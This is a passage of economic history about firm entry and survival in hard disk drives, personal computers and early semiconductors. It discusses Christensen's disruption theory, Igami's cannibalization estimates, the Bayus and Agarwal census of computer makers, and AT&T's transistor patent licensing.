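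Entrants outlasted the 17 original firms, but by less than the table shows. The original firms had to survive the whole period, while an entrant of 1988 had to survive only two years to count as remaining in 1990. The counts also combine acquisitions with failures. Control Data's drive business, for example, was a going concern when the start-up Seagate bought it in 1989.

In 1983, more than 50 American companies made sealed drives, the type that became standard. By 1989 that number had fallen by about half, even though the market was growing rapidly. The value of drives produced grew by 35% a year from 1975 to 1989, when the world market passed $13 billion.

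### How smaller drives let new firms in

The disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. When it first appeared, each new size held less data than the one before, so the established firms' best customers had little use for it. Mainframes used 14-inch drives, minicomputers 8-inch drives and desktop computers 5.25-inch drives.

In 1980 Seagate introduced the first 5.25-inch drive. It held too little data for most minicomputers, but desktop computer makers needed a small drive and could accept the lower capacity. Seagate could therefore sell to customers whom the 8-inch drive makers barely served. Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) argues that established makers missed such markets because they paid close attention to their leading customers. Their salespeople could easily find out what a minicomputer maker wanted next but had few contacts at companies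 just starting to build desktop machines.

The small drives then improved faster than the established customers' needs grew. Christensen and colleagues estimated that capacity within one size of drive grew about 50% a year. Denser recording supplied 35%, and engineers got the rest by fitting more disks and heads into the same box. Suppose that established customers want 100 megabytes, that their needs grow by 20% a year, and that a new small drive holds 20 megabytes. At these rates the small drive catches up during the eighth year, though the customers' needs have more than tripled by then. Once it holds enough, they have little reason to pay for a bigger one. The entrant has also spent those years learning to make small drives in volume.

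Igami (2013), a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that across all four changes of drive size, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size. Those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Poor engineering does not seem to explain why incumbents lagged or never moved, since Christensen found no statistically significant difference between the performance that entrants and established firms got out of the same components.

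Christensen used this history to distinguish sustaining innovations from disruptive ones. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways its existing customers already value, and incumbents usually lead in developing it, even when the technology is radically new. A disruptive innovation is worse by those customers' standards but is smaller, cheaper or easier to use, so it first sells to other people. Incumbents ignore it partly because the new market looks too small to matter.

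The desktop market turned Seagate from a start-up into an established firm. Conner Peripherals and Quantum then took the lead in 3.5-inch drives, and by 1988 Seagate's revenue had begun to stagnate.

### New customers and new components

If Christensen was right, an entrant's choice of customers should have mattered more than its technology. He first tested this in 1993 by sorting entrants by market and technology. Of those that took proven technology into a new market, 65% succeeded, compared with 38% of those that took new technology into a new market. In established markets, 11% of entrants succeeded, whether their technology was proven or new.

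In a 1996 study, Christensen and two colleagues examined exit instead, using a method that handles censored firms. They estimated the odds that a firm would leave the market in a given year and tested which characteristics raised or lowered those odds. The final model retained five characteristics. The multipliers below are calculated from its coefficients.

| Characteristic | Odds of exit multiplied by |
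|---|---|
| Sales of $150 million a year rather than $30 million | 0.12 |
| Entered between 1980 and 1983 | 0.22 |
| Used the sealed "Winchester" design | 0.31 |
| Built the control electronics into the drive | 0.43 |
| Entered a new market with a new architecture | 0.52 |

A firm with an 80% yearly chance of exit has odds of exit of four to one. Multiplying these odds by 0.52 gives about two to one, or a 67% chance. Only a small firm with none of the other advantages has yearly exit rates this high.

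"Architecture" here means the way the parts fit together. In an 8-inch drive, a motor in the corner usually turned the disks with a belt. Seagate's 5.25-inch drive had no room for that, so it used a flat motor under the disks. The magnetic recording was the same in both.

New components did much less for survival. The researchers tested two that eventually became standard, the flat motor and a more precise motor for moving the heads. The flat motor's effect was no longer significant once they accounted for other characteristics, and the head motor had no significant effect even when they tested it alone. They concluded that entering a new market with proven components was safer than entering an established one with better components.

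The model supports the claim about markets better than the claim about components. Its "new market" category required a new architecture but did not account for whether every component was proven. Entering a new market predicted survival almost as well alone as combined with a new architecture, so most of the benefit may have come from the new customers.

Large sales may have kept firms alive, but a firm that is about to fail usually sells less, so causation could run the other way. The researchers also chose the 1980 to 1983 window already knowing the industry's history. They thought earlier entrants had learned habits that became useless once a dominant design emerged. Agarwal and Bayus, by contrast, found across many industries that the earliest entrants survived best.

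### What patents and money were worth

These results suggest that a technical lead gave a drive maker little protection. Competitors could usually get the same improved components, and good designs spread quickly. Four companies (IBM, Shugart Associates, Seagate and Quantum) introduced the four main features of the dominant design. In 1983 Maxtor, a new entrant, became the first to combine them all in one drive. By 1990 nearly all new drives had them.

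The Scottish start-up Rodime had an even better claim to reward, since it pioneered the 3.5-inch drive, which became the standard size in desktop computers. Its revenue passed $100 million for a time, but it left the market in 1991. Its patent on the drive outlasted the business, as EMI's did with the scanner, and Rodime was still suing Seagate over it in 1999.

The 1996 study didn't include patents, so none of this tests them directly. Igami and Jai Subrahmanyam's *Patent Statistics as an Innovation Indicator?* (2019) compared drive makers' patents with the new products they brought out between 1976 and 1998. Among firms that innovated, conglomerates and larger firms patented more than specialized start-ups. Even if the 1996 study had counted patents, a start-up with few could have been as inventive as a big competitor with many.

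Being bought by a larger company did not guarantee survival. By the mid-1970s larger companies had bought five drive makers around Los Angeles. Four soon disappeared, and Xerox closed the last, Century Data, in 1988. Xerox had also bought Shugart Associates for $40 million in 1977 and expanded it into hard drives. That business brought in about $400 million in total revenue but never made a profit, and Xerox closed it in 1985. In Bell's census, by contrast, start-ups that merged had done better than those that stayed independent.

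Start-ups also had plenty of money. William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson's *Capital Market Myopia* (1985) reports that venture capital firms put almost $400 million into 43 makers of sealed drives between 1977 and 1984. The stock market valued twelve of these companies at a total of more than $5 billion in mid-1983, but only about $1.4 billion by the end of 1984. Investors' mistake was to fund dozens of companies that each needed a large share of the same market. They evidently had not expected the incumbents to crush these start-ups, but many of the start-ups' most dangerous competitors were other start-ups.

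### Why incumbents moved late

Christensen argued that the incumbents delayed because they listened to the wrong customers. The economist Mitsuru Igami asked how much of the delay ordinary profit-seeking could explain. He studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly.

Three things could affect when an incumbent launched a new product. It might wait to avoid cannibalization, or taking sales from its own older product. It might hurry to pre-empt rivals, since a crowded market would deter some of them. It might also have higher or lower development costs than an entrant.

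Suppose an incumbent makes a profit of $8 million a year from 5.25-inch drives. Launching a 3.5-inch drive would add $7 million in profit from the new drive but cut its profit on the old drives to $3 million. The incumbent would therefore gain only $2 million a year overall, while an entrant with the same drive would gain the full $7 million. But if a rival would otherwise launch the drive and cut the incumbent's old profit to $3 million, launching first would be worth $7 million a year to the incumbent too.

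Igami's model applies this reasoning to every firm in every year. Leaving out chance differences between firms, the choices are:

- An incumbent launches the new drive if the value of making both sizes, minus the value of making only the old one, is greater than its cost of development.
- An entrant launches if the value of making the new drive is greater than its cost of entry.

"Value" means expected future profit, with later years counting for less. It depends on how many competitors make each drive size, which depends on what every firm decides.

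Igami separated the forces in three steps. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, which determines how much cannibalization costs. He then worked out production costs, and from these the profit a firm would earn against any number of competitors. Finally, he looked for the development and entry costs that best explained when firms launched, waited or left, as recorded in *Disk/Trend Report*.

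After fitting the model to the real industry, Igami could remove one force at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent in two, so that an independent company decided whether to launch the new drive without regard to sales of the old one. In the published version, Igami (2017) found that cannibalization could explain at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants in adopting the new drive.

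He removed pre-emption by having incumbents assume that potential entrants would not react to them. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of this kind of modelling, reports that the number of incumbents that eventually adopted the new drive then fell by 38%. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be added. The second is also less reliable, because it requires firms to hold beliefs that are false in the model.

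The most surprising result was that incumbents moved to the new drive late even though the move cost them less than it cost entrants. The survey puts the cost of the move at between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion, roughly a year's research and development budget for a specialist like Seagate. Incumbents' existing skills and facilities more than made up for any hindrance from bureaucracy or old habits. The comparison is slightly unfair to entrants, however, because their figure includes the cost of setting up a business as well as developing a drive.

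The incumbents that did switch seem to have survived more often than the entrants. According to Igami's 2013 draft, seven incumbents were making both sizes at the peak, and ten entrants were making only the new one. Four of the incumbents and three of the entrants were left in 1998. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern resembles Klepper and Simons's finding that radio makers outlasted newcomers in television.

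Igami showed that an incumbent could fully understand the new drive, be able to develop it more cheaply than anyone else, and still have a good financial reason to wait. This does not show that Christensen was wrong. Igami chose two sizes that competed for the same buyers, which is the case in which cannibalization should matter most and neglect of new customers least. His draft also assumed that firms correctly foresaw how demand would grow, which rules out the possibility that incumbents misjudged the new market.

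### Lepore's objections

In June 2014 the Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in a *New Yorker* essay, *The Disruption Machine*. She thought he had chosen his cases to suit his argument, and that even the disk-drive history did not support his theory.

One of her objections was to Christensen's definition of success. In his early research, he counted a company as successful if its revenue passed $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, even if it later left the market. A company like Rodime would be a success by that standard. The objection is fair for the 65%, 38% and 11% success rates. It doesn't apply to the 1996 study, which measured exit and also found that entering a new market helped. However, both studies used the same industry records and covered periods that ended at about the same time.

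Lepore also pointed out that Seagate, supposedly a victim of the 3.5-inch drive, had doubled its sales to $2.4 billion between 1989 and 1990 and was the largest company in the industry by 1997. Christensen had partly answered this in 1993. Much of the growth came from Seagate's purchase of Control Data's drive business, which brought in about $1 billion of revenue in 1989. He and most observers believed the purchase had saved the company. He ranked Seagate a weak third by 1993 in drives for personal computers, its original market. Both accounts can be true, because Seagate lost ground in the way the theory describes and then recovered through the acquisition.

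She argued more broadly that the industry had changed less than Christensen suggested, and that firms good at steady improvement had won in the end. Later events mostly support her. Igami's records list 178 drive makers between 1977 and 1999, and he and Kosuke Uetake later described how the number of global makers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016, leaving Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Only Seagate entered as a start-up. Western Digital already made disk controllers when it bought Tandon's struggling drive business in 1988, and Toshiba was a large electronics company.

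Christensen replied in an interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek* the same month. He accused Lepore of breaking the same rules of scholarship she said he had broken, and of ignoring his later writing, in which he had revised the theory. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), he and two co-authors wrote that disruptive entrants often fail, and that success should not be part of the definition of disruption. That fits the disk-drive counts, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting which entrants will survive.

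### The theory in other industries

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made a wider check in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and consulted 79 experts on the industries concerned. They asked whether each case had the four elements of the theory:

- Incumbents were steadily improving their products.
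- The improvements went beyond what customers needed.
- Incumbents had the ability to respond to the newcomer but did not use it.
- Incumbents floundered as a result.

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) fitted all four. That is a poor result, especially since Christensen and his co-author had picked the examples. In other cases the experts described problems that closer attention to the newcomer might not have solved, such as the cost of old commitments or a change in economies of scale.

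The 9% may be less bad than it sounds, because a case had to pass four tests. If each element were present in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would appear together in only about 9%. Most cases also depended on the judgement of a single expert who already knew the result of the contest.

A more basic problem with using the survey for base rates is that all 77 cases were supposed examples of disruption, so it can't show how often a cheap, inferior product appeared and the incumbents still won. To measure that, researchers would need to identify potentially disruptive entrants before knowing the outcome, and they still disagree about which ones qualify. Konno (2026) closely examined 149 documents on the theory, found unresolved issues and proposed another definition.

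## Personal computers, 1974 to 1994

Seagate's small drives went into desktop computers, and most of the companies that built those computers were start-ups too. Hobbyists bought the earliest machines as kits. In 1977 Apple, Commodore and the electronics retailer Tandy began selling ready-made ones, and they sold hundreds of thousands over the next few years. IBM released the IBM PC in August 1981. It led the mainframe market but was new to personal computers, so it counts here as a diversifying entrant, while Apple, then only five years old, counts as an incumbent.

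### A census of 623 makers

*The Role of Pre-Entry Experience, Entry Timing, and Product Technology Strategies* (Bayus and Agarwal, 2007) has the best count of personal computer makers. It uses a yearly census by the market-research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) of every company that built personal computers in the United States between 1974 and 1994, including foreign subsidiaries. The census lists 623 makers. Personal computers here are general-purpose, single-user machines with a microprocessor that sold for less than $15,000, excluding workstations.

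Bayus and Agarwal sorted the firms by looking up each one in the *Thomas Register*, a national buying guide to American manufacturers. They classed a firm as a diversifying entrant if it appeared there in the year before it first sold a personal computer. They checked the results against company histories and a news database, and classed the remaining firms, almost 75% of the total, as start-ups. The label describes the company, not its founders, so Compaq counts as a start-up even though its three founders had just left Texas Instruments.

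A firm's exit year is the last year in which it sold any personal computers, so a large company that stopped selling them counts as an exit, as in Bell's census. Firms still selling them in 1994 are treated as censored. Acquisitions complicate the data less than they do for disk drives, because they were rare and the acquired firm usually continued as a separate business, as NCR did after AT&T bought it in 1991.

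By this measure, 78% of the makers had exited before 1994. The remaining 22% is close to the 24% of ventures that survived in Bell's minicomputer census, though some of these makers had only just entered. On average, about 16% of operating firms left the market each year. If that rate had applied to every firm in every year, 42% of entrants would have lasted five years. Of the manufacturing establishments that opened in the year to March 2013, 57.7% lasted that long.

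Among personal-computer makers, the hazard rose as a firm aged, whereas it falls with age among American businesses in general. It roughly doubled between a firm's first year and its fifth if its sales and the number of competitors stayed the same. Bayus and Agarwal argue that a young company suits the technology of its day and then has to survive one change of technology after another. Growth could offset the increase, as each extra 10,000 computers a firm sold in a year was associated with a hazard about 20% lower in the next.

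All these exits happened while new firms were still entering the market. Sales grew from a few thousand computers in 1975 to more than 18 million in 1994, and the number of makers rose until 1989, when it reached almost 250.

### When experience stopped helping

On average, diversifying entrants and start-ups were equally likely to exit. But the average hides a change over time, which Bayus and Agarwal found by letting the effect of experience depend on the year of entry. In their model, being a diversifying entrant changes the logarithm of the hazard by

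−0.844 + 0.066 × (year of entry − 1973)

For a firm that entered in 1975, this is −0.844 + 0.132, or −0.712. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives a hazard ratio of 0.49, so the firm's hazard was about half that of a start-up of the same year, size and age. The last column below shows what the ratio would mean if the start-up had a 16% chance of exiting each year.

| Year of entry | Change in log hazard | Hazard ratio | Diversifying entrant's yearly chance of exit |
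|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | −0.712 | 0.49 | 8% |
| 1980 | −0.382 | 0.68 | 11% |
| 1985 | −0.052 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 1990 | +0.278 | 1.32 | 21% |

The advantage disappears after 12.8 years, when 0.066 times the number of years equals 0.844. Diversifying firms that entered in 1985 were still very slightly more likely to survive than start-ups, and those that entered in 1986 were very slightly less likely. (One sentence in the article reverses the two signs, but its table of estimates and its conclusions agree with these figures.) The pattern held when Bayus and Agarwal left out IBM, Apple, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and when they measured market share instead of survival.

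Relevant experience seems to have helped firms survive. For firms that entered in 1980, the estimates imply a hazard ratio of 0.56 for those with related technical experience, such as makers of minicomputers or video games, and 0.36 for those like IBM that also knew the customers. Firms from unrelated businesses had no measurable advantage. These groups are small, and the differences among the firms with relevant experience could be due to chance.

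Starting late still reduced a firm's chances of survival. Other things equal, each year's delay raised the hazard by about 13% for a start-up and about 20% for a diversifying entrant, which is why the start-ups caught up.

### Changing chips

Bayus and Agarwal trace the reversal to the processors that firms chose. In the 1970s a computer maker could buy processors from Intel, Motorola, Zilog, Mostek and several others, and nobody knew which would become the standard. Intel's x86 design was available from 1979, but it became dominant only after IBM chose it for the PC. By 1988 more than half of personal computers sold had an x86 processor.

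Experience did not help firms choose the winning processor. Among those that entered before 1985, 34% of start-ups and 33% of diversifying entrants began with an Intel processor, and these two groups survived about equally well. Among firms that began with other processors, start-ups had a hazard about 63% higher than diversifying entrants. In this group, 59% of the diversifying entrants later switched to Intel, compared with 34% of the start-ups. The diversifying entrants may have had the money to develop a second product line and been less attached to their first design.

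After 1984 nearly every firm that entered the market used an Intel processor and had to choose which generation to sell. The older chips usually sold best, so more than 80% of both start-ups and diversifying entrants began with one. Of those firms, 42% of the start-ups later added computers with the newest chip, compared with 28% of the diversifying entrants. Bayus and Agarwal think the diversifying entrants feared cannibalization, which Igami measured in disk drives, but their study did not measure it.

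IBM's behaviour fits their explanation. In 1985 Intel decided to be the only manufacturer of its next processor, the 386. IBM had the right to make the earlier chips itself and chose to stay with them for the time being. Compaq released a computer built around the 386 in 1986, before IBM had one.

The evidence is better for the early period than for the later one. Bayus and Agarwal report that among late entrants with older chips, start-ups survived longer than diversifying firms. They mark the difference as significant at the 10% level, but their test statistic is 2.52, slightly below the required 2.71. Contrary to their prediction, the late entrants most likely to survive were diversifying firms that began with the newest chip, though there were only 16 of these. It is fairly certain that experience lost its value over time, but less certain that it became a handicap.

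Another weakness of the switching rates is that companies that lasted longer had more time to change processors. Some firms may have switched because they survived, rather than the reverse. The same problem affects the finding that firms that ever sold an Intel computer had an 82% lower hazard than firms that never did.

### Betting on the wrong standard

*The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026), a history of the machine's first years, describes how DEC's head, Kenneth Olsen, resisted personal computers through the 1970s and changed his mind in 1980. DEC gave its first personal computer project $20 million and nine months, but its executives insisted on making almost everything in-house, including the floppy disks, and the computer took nearly three years to become widely available. By then DEC had two other personal computers, whose teams competed for the same software companies. DEC also found that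 an Intel processor was not enough to make a computer run IBM PC software.

DEC's Rainbow had an Intel processor and could use Microsoft's operating system, but it could not run most programs written for the IBM PC because its other hardware was different. DEC sold 23,000 Rainbows in 1983 and 13,000 Professionals, a more expensive model. It had put $900 million into three projects, including these two, and got almost nothing back. Tandy made the same mistake in 1983 with the Tandy 2000, which had a better Intel processor than IBM's. The next year it brought out a fully compatible machine, which kept it in the market into the 1990s. Bayus and Agarwal's data include each computer's processor but not whether it could run IBM's software, so the Rainbow and the Tandy 2000 would count as following the standard.

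Smaller companies could survive fewer mistakes. Dozens of them sold business computers that used CP/M, an operating system that ran on many makes. Vector Graphic, which Lore Harp and Carole Ely started in a suburban house in 1976, made a profit of $2.5 million on sales of $25 million in the year to June 1981. It raised $13 million on the stock market a few months after IBM launched its personal computer, and Harp hoped to make it a $200 million company by 1985.

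Vector expected CP/M to beat Microsoft's system, as did others who knew the market. In July 1982 the journalist James Fallows wrote in the *Atlantic* that "the war of standardization for personal computers is just about over" and that CP/M had won. But a disk from one CP/M computer would not always work in another, while every IBM-compatible machine could read an IBM disk. In 1983 the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 came out for the IBM PC alone, and businesses bought the computer to get the program. Vector filed for bankruptcy in 1985. Of the other CP/M makers, some switched to IBM's standard, a few found niches, such as Cromemco's graphics systems for television weather forecasts, and the rest soon failed.

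*Battle on the Wrong Field?* (Chen, Qian and Narayanan, 2017), a wider study, suggests that start-ups are at a disadvantage in this kind of contest in particular. It covers 134 technologies that 99 firms backed in 31 contests to set a standard in information technology between 1979 and 2007. It separates platforms, on which other products run, from add-ons. Windows is an example of a platform, and Adobe's PostScript, a language for controlling printers, is an example of an add-on.

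In contests over platforms, technologies from start-ups were more likely to disappear than those from established companies entering from other markets. No such difference appeared for add-ons or after a standard had emerged. One proposed explanation is that start-ups lacked credibility with customers, complementary assets and the ability to coordinate different kinds of work. All three would matter more for a platform, because other companies must decide to build on it.

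This agrees with the personal-computer census that experienced firms did better before the standard. For the period after it, Chen and colleagues found no difference, while Bayus and Agarwal found a small advantage for start-ups. The two studies also count different things. Chen and colleagues recorded when a technology disappeared, and a company can outlive its technology. Tandy did so when it gave up its own design, as did the diversifying entrants that moved to Intel.

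### Little capital and a lawful copy

A company could enter this market with very little factory space or equipment. According to Bell's 1984 article, an early minicomputer maker had to develop much of its own hardware and software, but by about 1978 a microcomputer maker could buy every part, from the processor to the programming languages, and only had to put the system together. Bell described the barriers to entry as "not very imposing" and thought a part-time president, a programmer and a few helpers could form such a company.

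IBM finished the PC quickly by buying most of the parts from other companies. DEC made its own, which took longer, cost more and gave it no advantage that buyers would pay for. DEC failed even though it had far more capital than any start-up, because money could not make up for a late and incompatible product. Bayus and Agarwal had no figures on how much each firm had raised, so they could not test whether money helped some start-ups outlast others.

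IBM built the PC from standard parts and published most of the design, so its main legal protection was the copyright on the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored on a chip that starts the computer and passes data between software and hardware. Software written for the IBM PC relied on the BIOS, so a compatible computer needed one that behaved the same way.

Copyright protects the wording of a program but not what the program does, so a competitor could use a "clean room" to reproduce what IBM's BIOS did. One group of engineers studied the BIOS and wrote a description of everything it did, and lawyers checked that the description contained none of IBM's code. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. If parts of it resembled IBM's, the competitor could show that nobody had copied them. The method would not have worked against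 a patent, which covers an invention even when someone else arrives at it independently.

Columbia Data Products used a clean room to make the first IBM PC clone in 1982, according to the Computer History Museum. But IBM sued Eagle for copying its BIOS, and Eagle had to stop production and write its own, according to the museum's *Eagle personal computer* page. Five years later, the Japanese company Matsushita agreed to pay a penalty for the same offence, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Matsushita to Pay IBM Over Infringement*.

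Soon a start-up no longer needed its own clean room. During 1983 and early 1984, Phoenix Technologies wrote a compatible BIOS that it licensed to any maker, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. Microsoft was also free to sell its operating system to IBM's competitors. When IBM released a more powerful model, the AT, more than a dozen companies hurried to copy it. *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT* reported that by April 1985, fifteen had agreed to buy from Phoenix.

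Apple's copyright was much more effective than IBM's. In August 1983 an appeals court ruled for Apple against Franklin, which had copied the Apple II's system software. After that, only one compatible machine, the Laser 128, remained on the American market, according to *Apple prevails over Franklin, August 30, 1983*. Apple owned all of its system software, whereas IBM owned only a small part, which competitors could rewrite. Apple was also the best-known company to survive these years without selling an Intel-based computer. The copyright probably helped, though Apple also had loyal customers in schools.

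The results for makers of IBM-compatible computers match what Teece's argument implies for a product that is easy to copy and needs only generic assets. Weak intellectual property protection made it easier for start-ups to enter, but it also made it harder for them to survive because many other firms could enter too. Prices and profit margins fell, and most of the firms left.

A few start-ups did extremely well. Within five years of sketching their first product, a portable computer compatible with IBM's, Compaq's founders were selling a billion dollars' worth of computers a year, according to The World's *Silicon cowboys* (2016).

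### Forecasts about IBM and Apple

IDC estimated that IBM had 17.3% of the market after its first full year, behind Apple with 26.6% and Tandy with 23.3%, and predicted that IBM would lead the following year. *Market Share for the PC* (Libes, 1983) reported this in April 1983, so the forecast was for 1984 at the latest. It is one of the few forecasts from this period that can be checked, and it was correct, at least by the value of American sales. IBM had 39% of those sales in June 1984, Apple 28% and Compaq 10%, according to Personal Computer News' *Dallas Sets The Scene For Next Chapter*.

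BusinessWeek declared IBM the winner in the headline of its October 1983 cover story, *Personal computers* (1983), and added, "The battle for supremacy is over, and few will survive." IBM had overtaken Apple that year in computers costing more than $1,000, with an estimated 26% of sales to Apple's 21%. The headline was a reasonable description of 1983, but it was wrong as a forecast about IBM, because makers of compatible computers later took most of the market that IBM had created.

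The market had more than 100 makers in every year from 1983 to 1994, but most of them were new. At the average exit rate of 16% a year, only about 15% of the firms selling computers in 1983 would have remained in 1994. BusinessWeek may have been right that few of the companies it had in mind would survive, but the average exit rate alone implied as much. IBM was not the only cause, since many exits came years later, when IBM's own share was shrinking.

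Bell was just as confident in October 1984, when he wrote that IBM's size meant it "can dominate any (and perhaps all) market segments" of information processing within a few years. The word "can" makes the claim hard to disprove, but home computers were an early test, since Bell mentioned that IBM was already working on them. IBM introduced a home model, the PCjr, in late 1983. Dealers expected to sell as many as IBM could make, and many observers thought the contest was over, according to Time's *New entries from IBM and Apple battle for attention*, which in 1984 called those predictions "too sunny". IBM stopped making the PCjr in March 1985, five months after Bell's article appeared.

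He also expected fewer than ten of the 100 or more workstation companies to survive, and said something similar would happen in personal computers. He gave no date, and the number of personal-computer makers kept rising for another five years. He thought Japanese companies were likely to dominate the market as they had consumer electronics, but none had come to lead it in the United States by 1994. He wrongly assumed that IBM would keep its sales because it had set the standard.

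By the 1990s, people were forecasting Apple's failure. In 1996 Josh Bernoff, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was certain that Apple was finished after hearing its chief executive, Gil Amelio, present his plans. The company was losing a great deal of money and had little hope of selling to corporations. Bernoff wrote a report for Forrester's clients with a section headed "Wake Up and Smell the Toast". Apple then bought NeXT, which Apple co-founder Steve Jobs had started after leaving the company. Jobs replaced Amelio in 1997, cancelled most of Apple's products and launched the iMac, which sold well enough to end the danger of bankruptcy.

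Bernoff revisited his 1996 prediction in *I predicted Apple would die*, after Apple had become worth a trillion dollars. "I was wrong in 1996," he wrote. "But I made the right prediction." He argues that Apple would have died under Amelio, and that its recovery took a series of events nobody could have foreseen.

He has a point, because a good forecast can turn out wrong. If ten companies each have a 90% chance of failing, at least one will probably survive, even if the odds were right. But Bernoff was certain of failure, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A forecast of an 80% chance of failure would have scored 0.64.

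His defence also understates Apple's chance of survival. The events he lists explain how Apple became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but to prove him wrong in 1996 it only had to stay in business, which it could have done as a much smaller company or with money from an investor. Boards often replace the head of a company that is losing money, so a forecast that depended on Amelio keeping his job was weak. Apple was also one of the largest sellers in an industry where, by Bayus and Agarwal's estimates, large sellers were much less likely to leave.

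## Semiconductors and the cost of factories

Makers of personal computers needed little capital because they could buy every part, including the processor. Chip factories, by contrast, became among the most expensive plants in any industry, so chips are a good test of whether high capital intensity keeps start-ups out. Start-ups kept entering the chip industry even as the cost of a factory rose about tenfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s.

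### From vacuum tubes to chips

The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch or amplify an electric current. Tubes were bulky and often burned out. In 1947 physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first working transistor, which did the same job in a small piece of semiconductor such as germanium or silicon. In 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild each devised a practical integrated circuit, or chip, which combines several transistors in one piece of material.

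Noyce's design used Fairchild's planar process, a way of making silicon transistors in large batches. According to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, the average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957 to 86 cents in 1965, while yearly sales rose from 1 million units to almost 275 million. The US military had spent millions of dollars improving transistor production, much of it at established electronics companies. The planar process made most of those production lines obsolete, so owning a factory early gave little protection when manufacturing methods could change so fast.

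### Tube makers against new firms

General Electric, RCA and the other tube makers saw the transistor's value quickly and had large laboratories to develop it. In television, companies with that kind of head start had beaten the newcomers. The economist John Tilton measured how the tube makers did in his 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*. Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce his figures for 1959, which put eight tube makers together with Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company:

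| | Government research money | Own research spending | Semiconductor sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric and eight tube makers | $12.7 million (78%) | $27.2 million (50%) | $149.5 million (37%) |
| New firms | $3.5 million (22%) | $26.8 million (50%) | $252.1 million (63%) |

Counting both sources of money, the established firms spent about 27 cents on research per dollar of sales, and the new firms spent 12 cents. Western Electric distorts the comparison somewhat because it worked mainly for the telephone network. Even so, the established firms' higher research spending had not won them a larger share of the market.

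Many of Tilton's new firms were established companies diversifying into semiconductors. Texas Instruments had made equipment for oil exploration, Motorola made radios, and Hughes Aircraft began making semiconductors for its own weapons systems. The 63% is therefore the share of all entrants, and the start-ups' share must have been smaller.

Some start-ups did well anyway. Herman Fialkov founded General Transistor in 1954 with $105,000, ignoring advice that only giant firms could hold a market. Time's *Transistor Transition*, an article from the late 1950s, named his company and Transitron among the small firms that had taken the lead in many high-quality semiconductors. The giants still dominated transistors for consumer products. The advice to Fialkov included no date, so it can't be scored, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. General Transistor merged with the larger General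 Instrument in 1960.

The tube makers' position then got worse. Five of them were among the ten leading American sellers of transistors in 1955, but RCA was the only tube maker among the ten leading sellers of integrated circuits in 1975. A company that dropped off such a list may still have been in the business. The lists also leave out companies that made chips only for their own use, such as IBM, which by the 1970s was the largest chip producer in the world.

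Langlois and Steinmueller cite the explanation that a big electronics company's semiconductor division made up a small part of total sales, so senior managers gave it little attention and little freedom. At Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola, semiconductors dominated the company's strategy. This explanation also fits General Electric's and RCA's failures in computers.

Radio makers could sell televisions through their existing dealers, but the most valuable early customer for transistors was the military, which would pay high prices for performance and cared little who supplied it. In 1959 new firms made 69% of sales to the military, slightly more than their share of the whole market. Those orders funded the experience that later lowered costs.

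### AT&T opens its patents

AT&T owned the patents on the transistor and could have made entry much harder, but in 1952 it offered to license them to other companies on standard terms. A licensee paid $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). The royalty was 5% of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2% from 1953. At 2%, the advance covered the royalties on the first $1.25 million of sales. General Transistor's starting capital would have paid for four such advances.

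That April, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies spent nine days learning how to make transistors, and over 30 companies bought licences afterwards. AT&T offered generous terms partly because the government had sued it for monopoly in 1949, and high licence prices would have drawn attention to its power. Its engineers also expected to learn from other companies' improvements.

The antitrust suit against AT&T ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree covering 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Anyone could now use them without paying, except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with AT&T. The decree also confined AT&T to telecommunications. New chipmakers therefore never had to compete in the open market with the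 company that had invented the transistor and had factories and more expertise than anyone.

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether free access helped by counting how often other companies' patents cited AT&T's. They compared these counts with those for other owners' patents of the same age and technical class that had been cited equally often before the suit. Over the five years after the decree, citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. The increase appeared only outside telecommunications equipment. In that market, free patents were of little use to entrants because the main customers, AT&T's own operating companies, bought from Western Electric.

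The decree seems to have mattered less for the transistor than the 1952 licences did. Using a similar method, Nagler and colleagues found that citations to 72 transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to comparable patents once AT&T began licensing and teaching, but did not rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. Apparently the modest fee had kept few inventors out, and being able to get a licence was more important. The study can't fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training, or show whether the later inventions would have come a few years later anyway. Because citations measure invention, neither study shows how many of the firms that used the patents survived.

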